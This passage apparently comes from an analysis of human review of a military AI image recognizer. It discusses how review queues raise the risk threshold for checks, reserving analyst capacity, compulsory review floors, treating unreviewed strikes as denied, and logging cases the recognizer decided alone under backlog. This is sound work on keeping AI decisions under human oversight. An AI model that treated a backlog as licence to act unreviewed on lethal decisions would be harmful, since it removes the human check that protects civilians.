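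Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, show that this can happen even if nobody is tired or careless. In their model, people check AI-produced drafts, and time spent on one draft delays all the others. When risky drafts became more common but the number of drafts stayed the same, the minimum risk that justified a check rose from 11 to 33 percent. People would therefore check a draft with a 20 percent chance of containing an error when risky drafts were less common, but not when they were more common. Bartolucci and Vivo note that the riskiness and volume of work often rise together.

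A fixed threshold doesn't solve this, because it keeps sending cases to analysts who can't reach them in time. Many cases then go without a useful review, and the order of arrival determines which ones. A backlog rule at least keeps the most doubtful cases for review. But it chooses well only if its costs reflect how serious each error is, and the worked example gives every error the same cost. If missing a launcher cost 10 instead of 1, a case with a 10 percent chance of being a missed launcher would have an expected error cost of 1.0. That is above the marginal cost of 0.91 with seven cases waiting, so an analyst would still see it. Raising the cost of every error during a firefight wouldn't help in the same way, because it would just fill the queue.

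One solution is to reserve some capacity for serious cases. The software could stop deferring ordinary cases once five of the eight places were full, keeping three for serious ones. Or a unit could keep one of its three analysts free for emergencies. At 70 percent utilization, the other two can review 42 ordinary cases an hour instead of 63, so the maximum deferral rate falls from 10.5 to 7 percent. The third analyst could recheck dismissed cases in quiet hours, since that work is easy to interrupt.

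Another option is to set a floor, so that certain cases always go to a person however long the queue is. Wang and Rachev prove that if compulsory reviews arrive faster on average than the staff can clear them, either the queue grows without limit or the unit has to break its own rule. For urgent cases, keeping the average below that limit isn't enough, because the staff also have to keep up with compulsory reviews during the busiest hours.

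The software also has to identify which cases are grave. A rule that defers any case with a child present will fail when the recognizer doesn't detect the child. As with queue priorities, it would be safer to rely on facts from outside the imagery, such as a planned strike.

For some decisions, the unit can wait. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes that if no reviewer can respond while an action is still reversible, the system should treat the action as denied. This rule suits a strike on a doubtful vehicle but not a warning to a convoy, because delaying the warning until someone reviews the sighting could be fatal. Even for a strike, a commander who believes the vehicle is about to attack may not accept the delay, as the Uruzgan case showed.

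Whichever option a unit chooses, it should record every case that the recognizer decided alone because of the backlog but would have deferred to an analyst if the queue had been empty. Analysts can review a sample of these cases when the fighting stops. Without that review, most of the evidence about the recognizer's accuracy will come from quiet hours, and nobody will know how often it is wrong in the smoke and dust of a battle.
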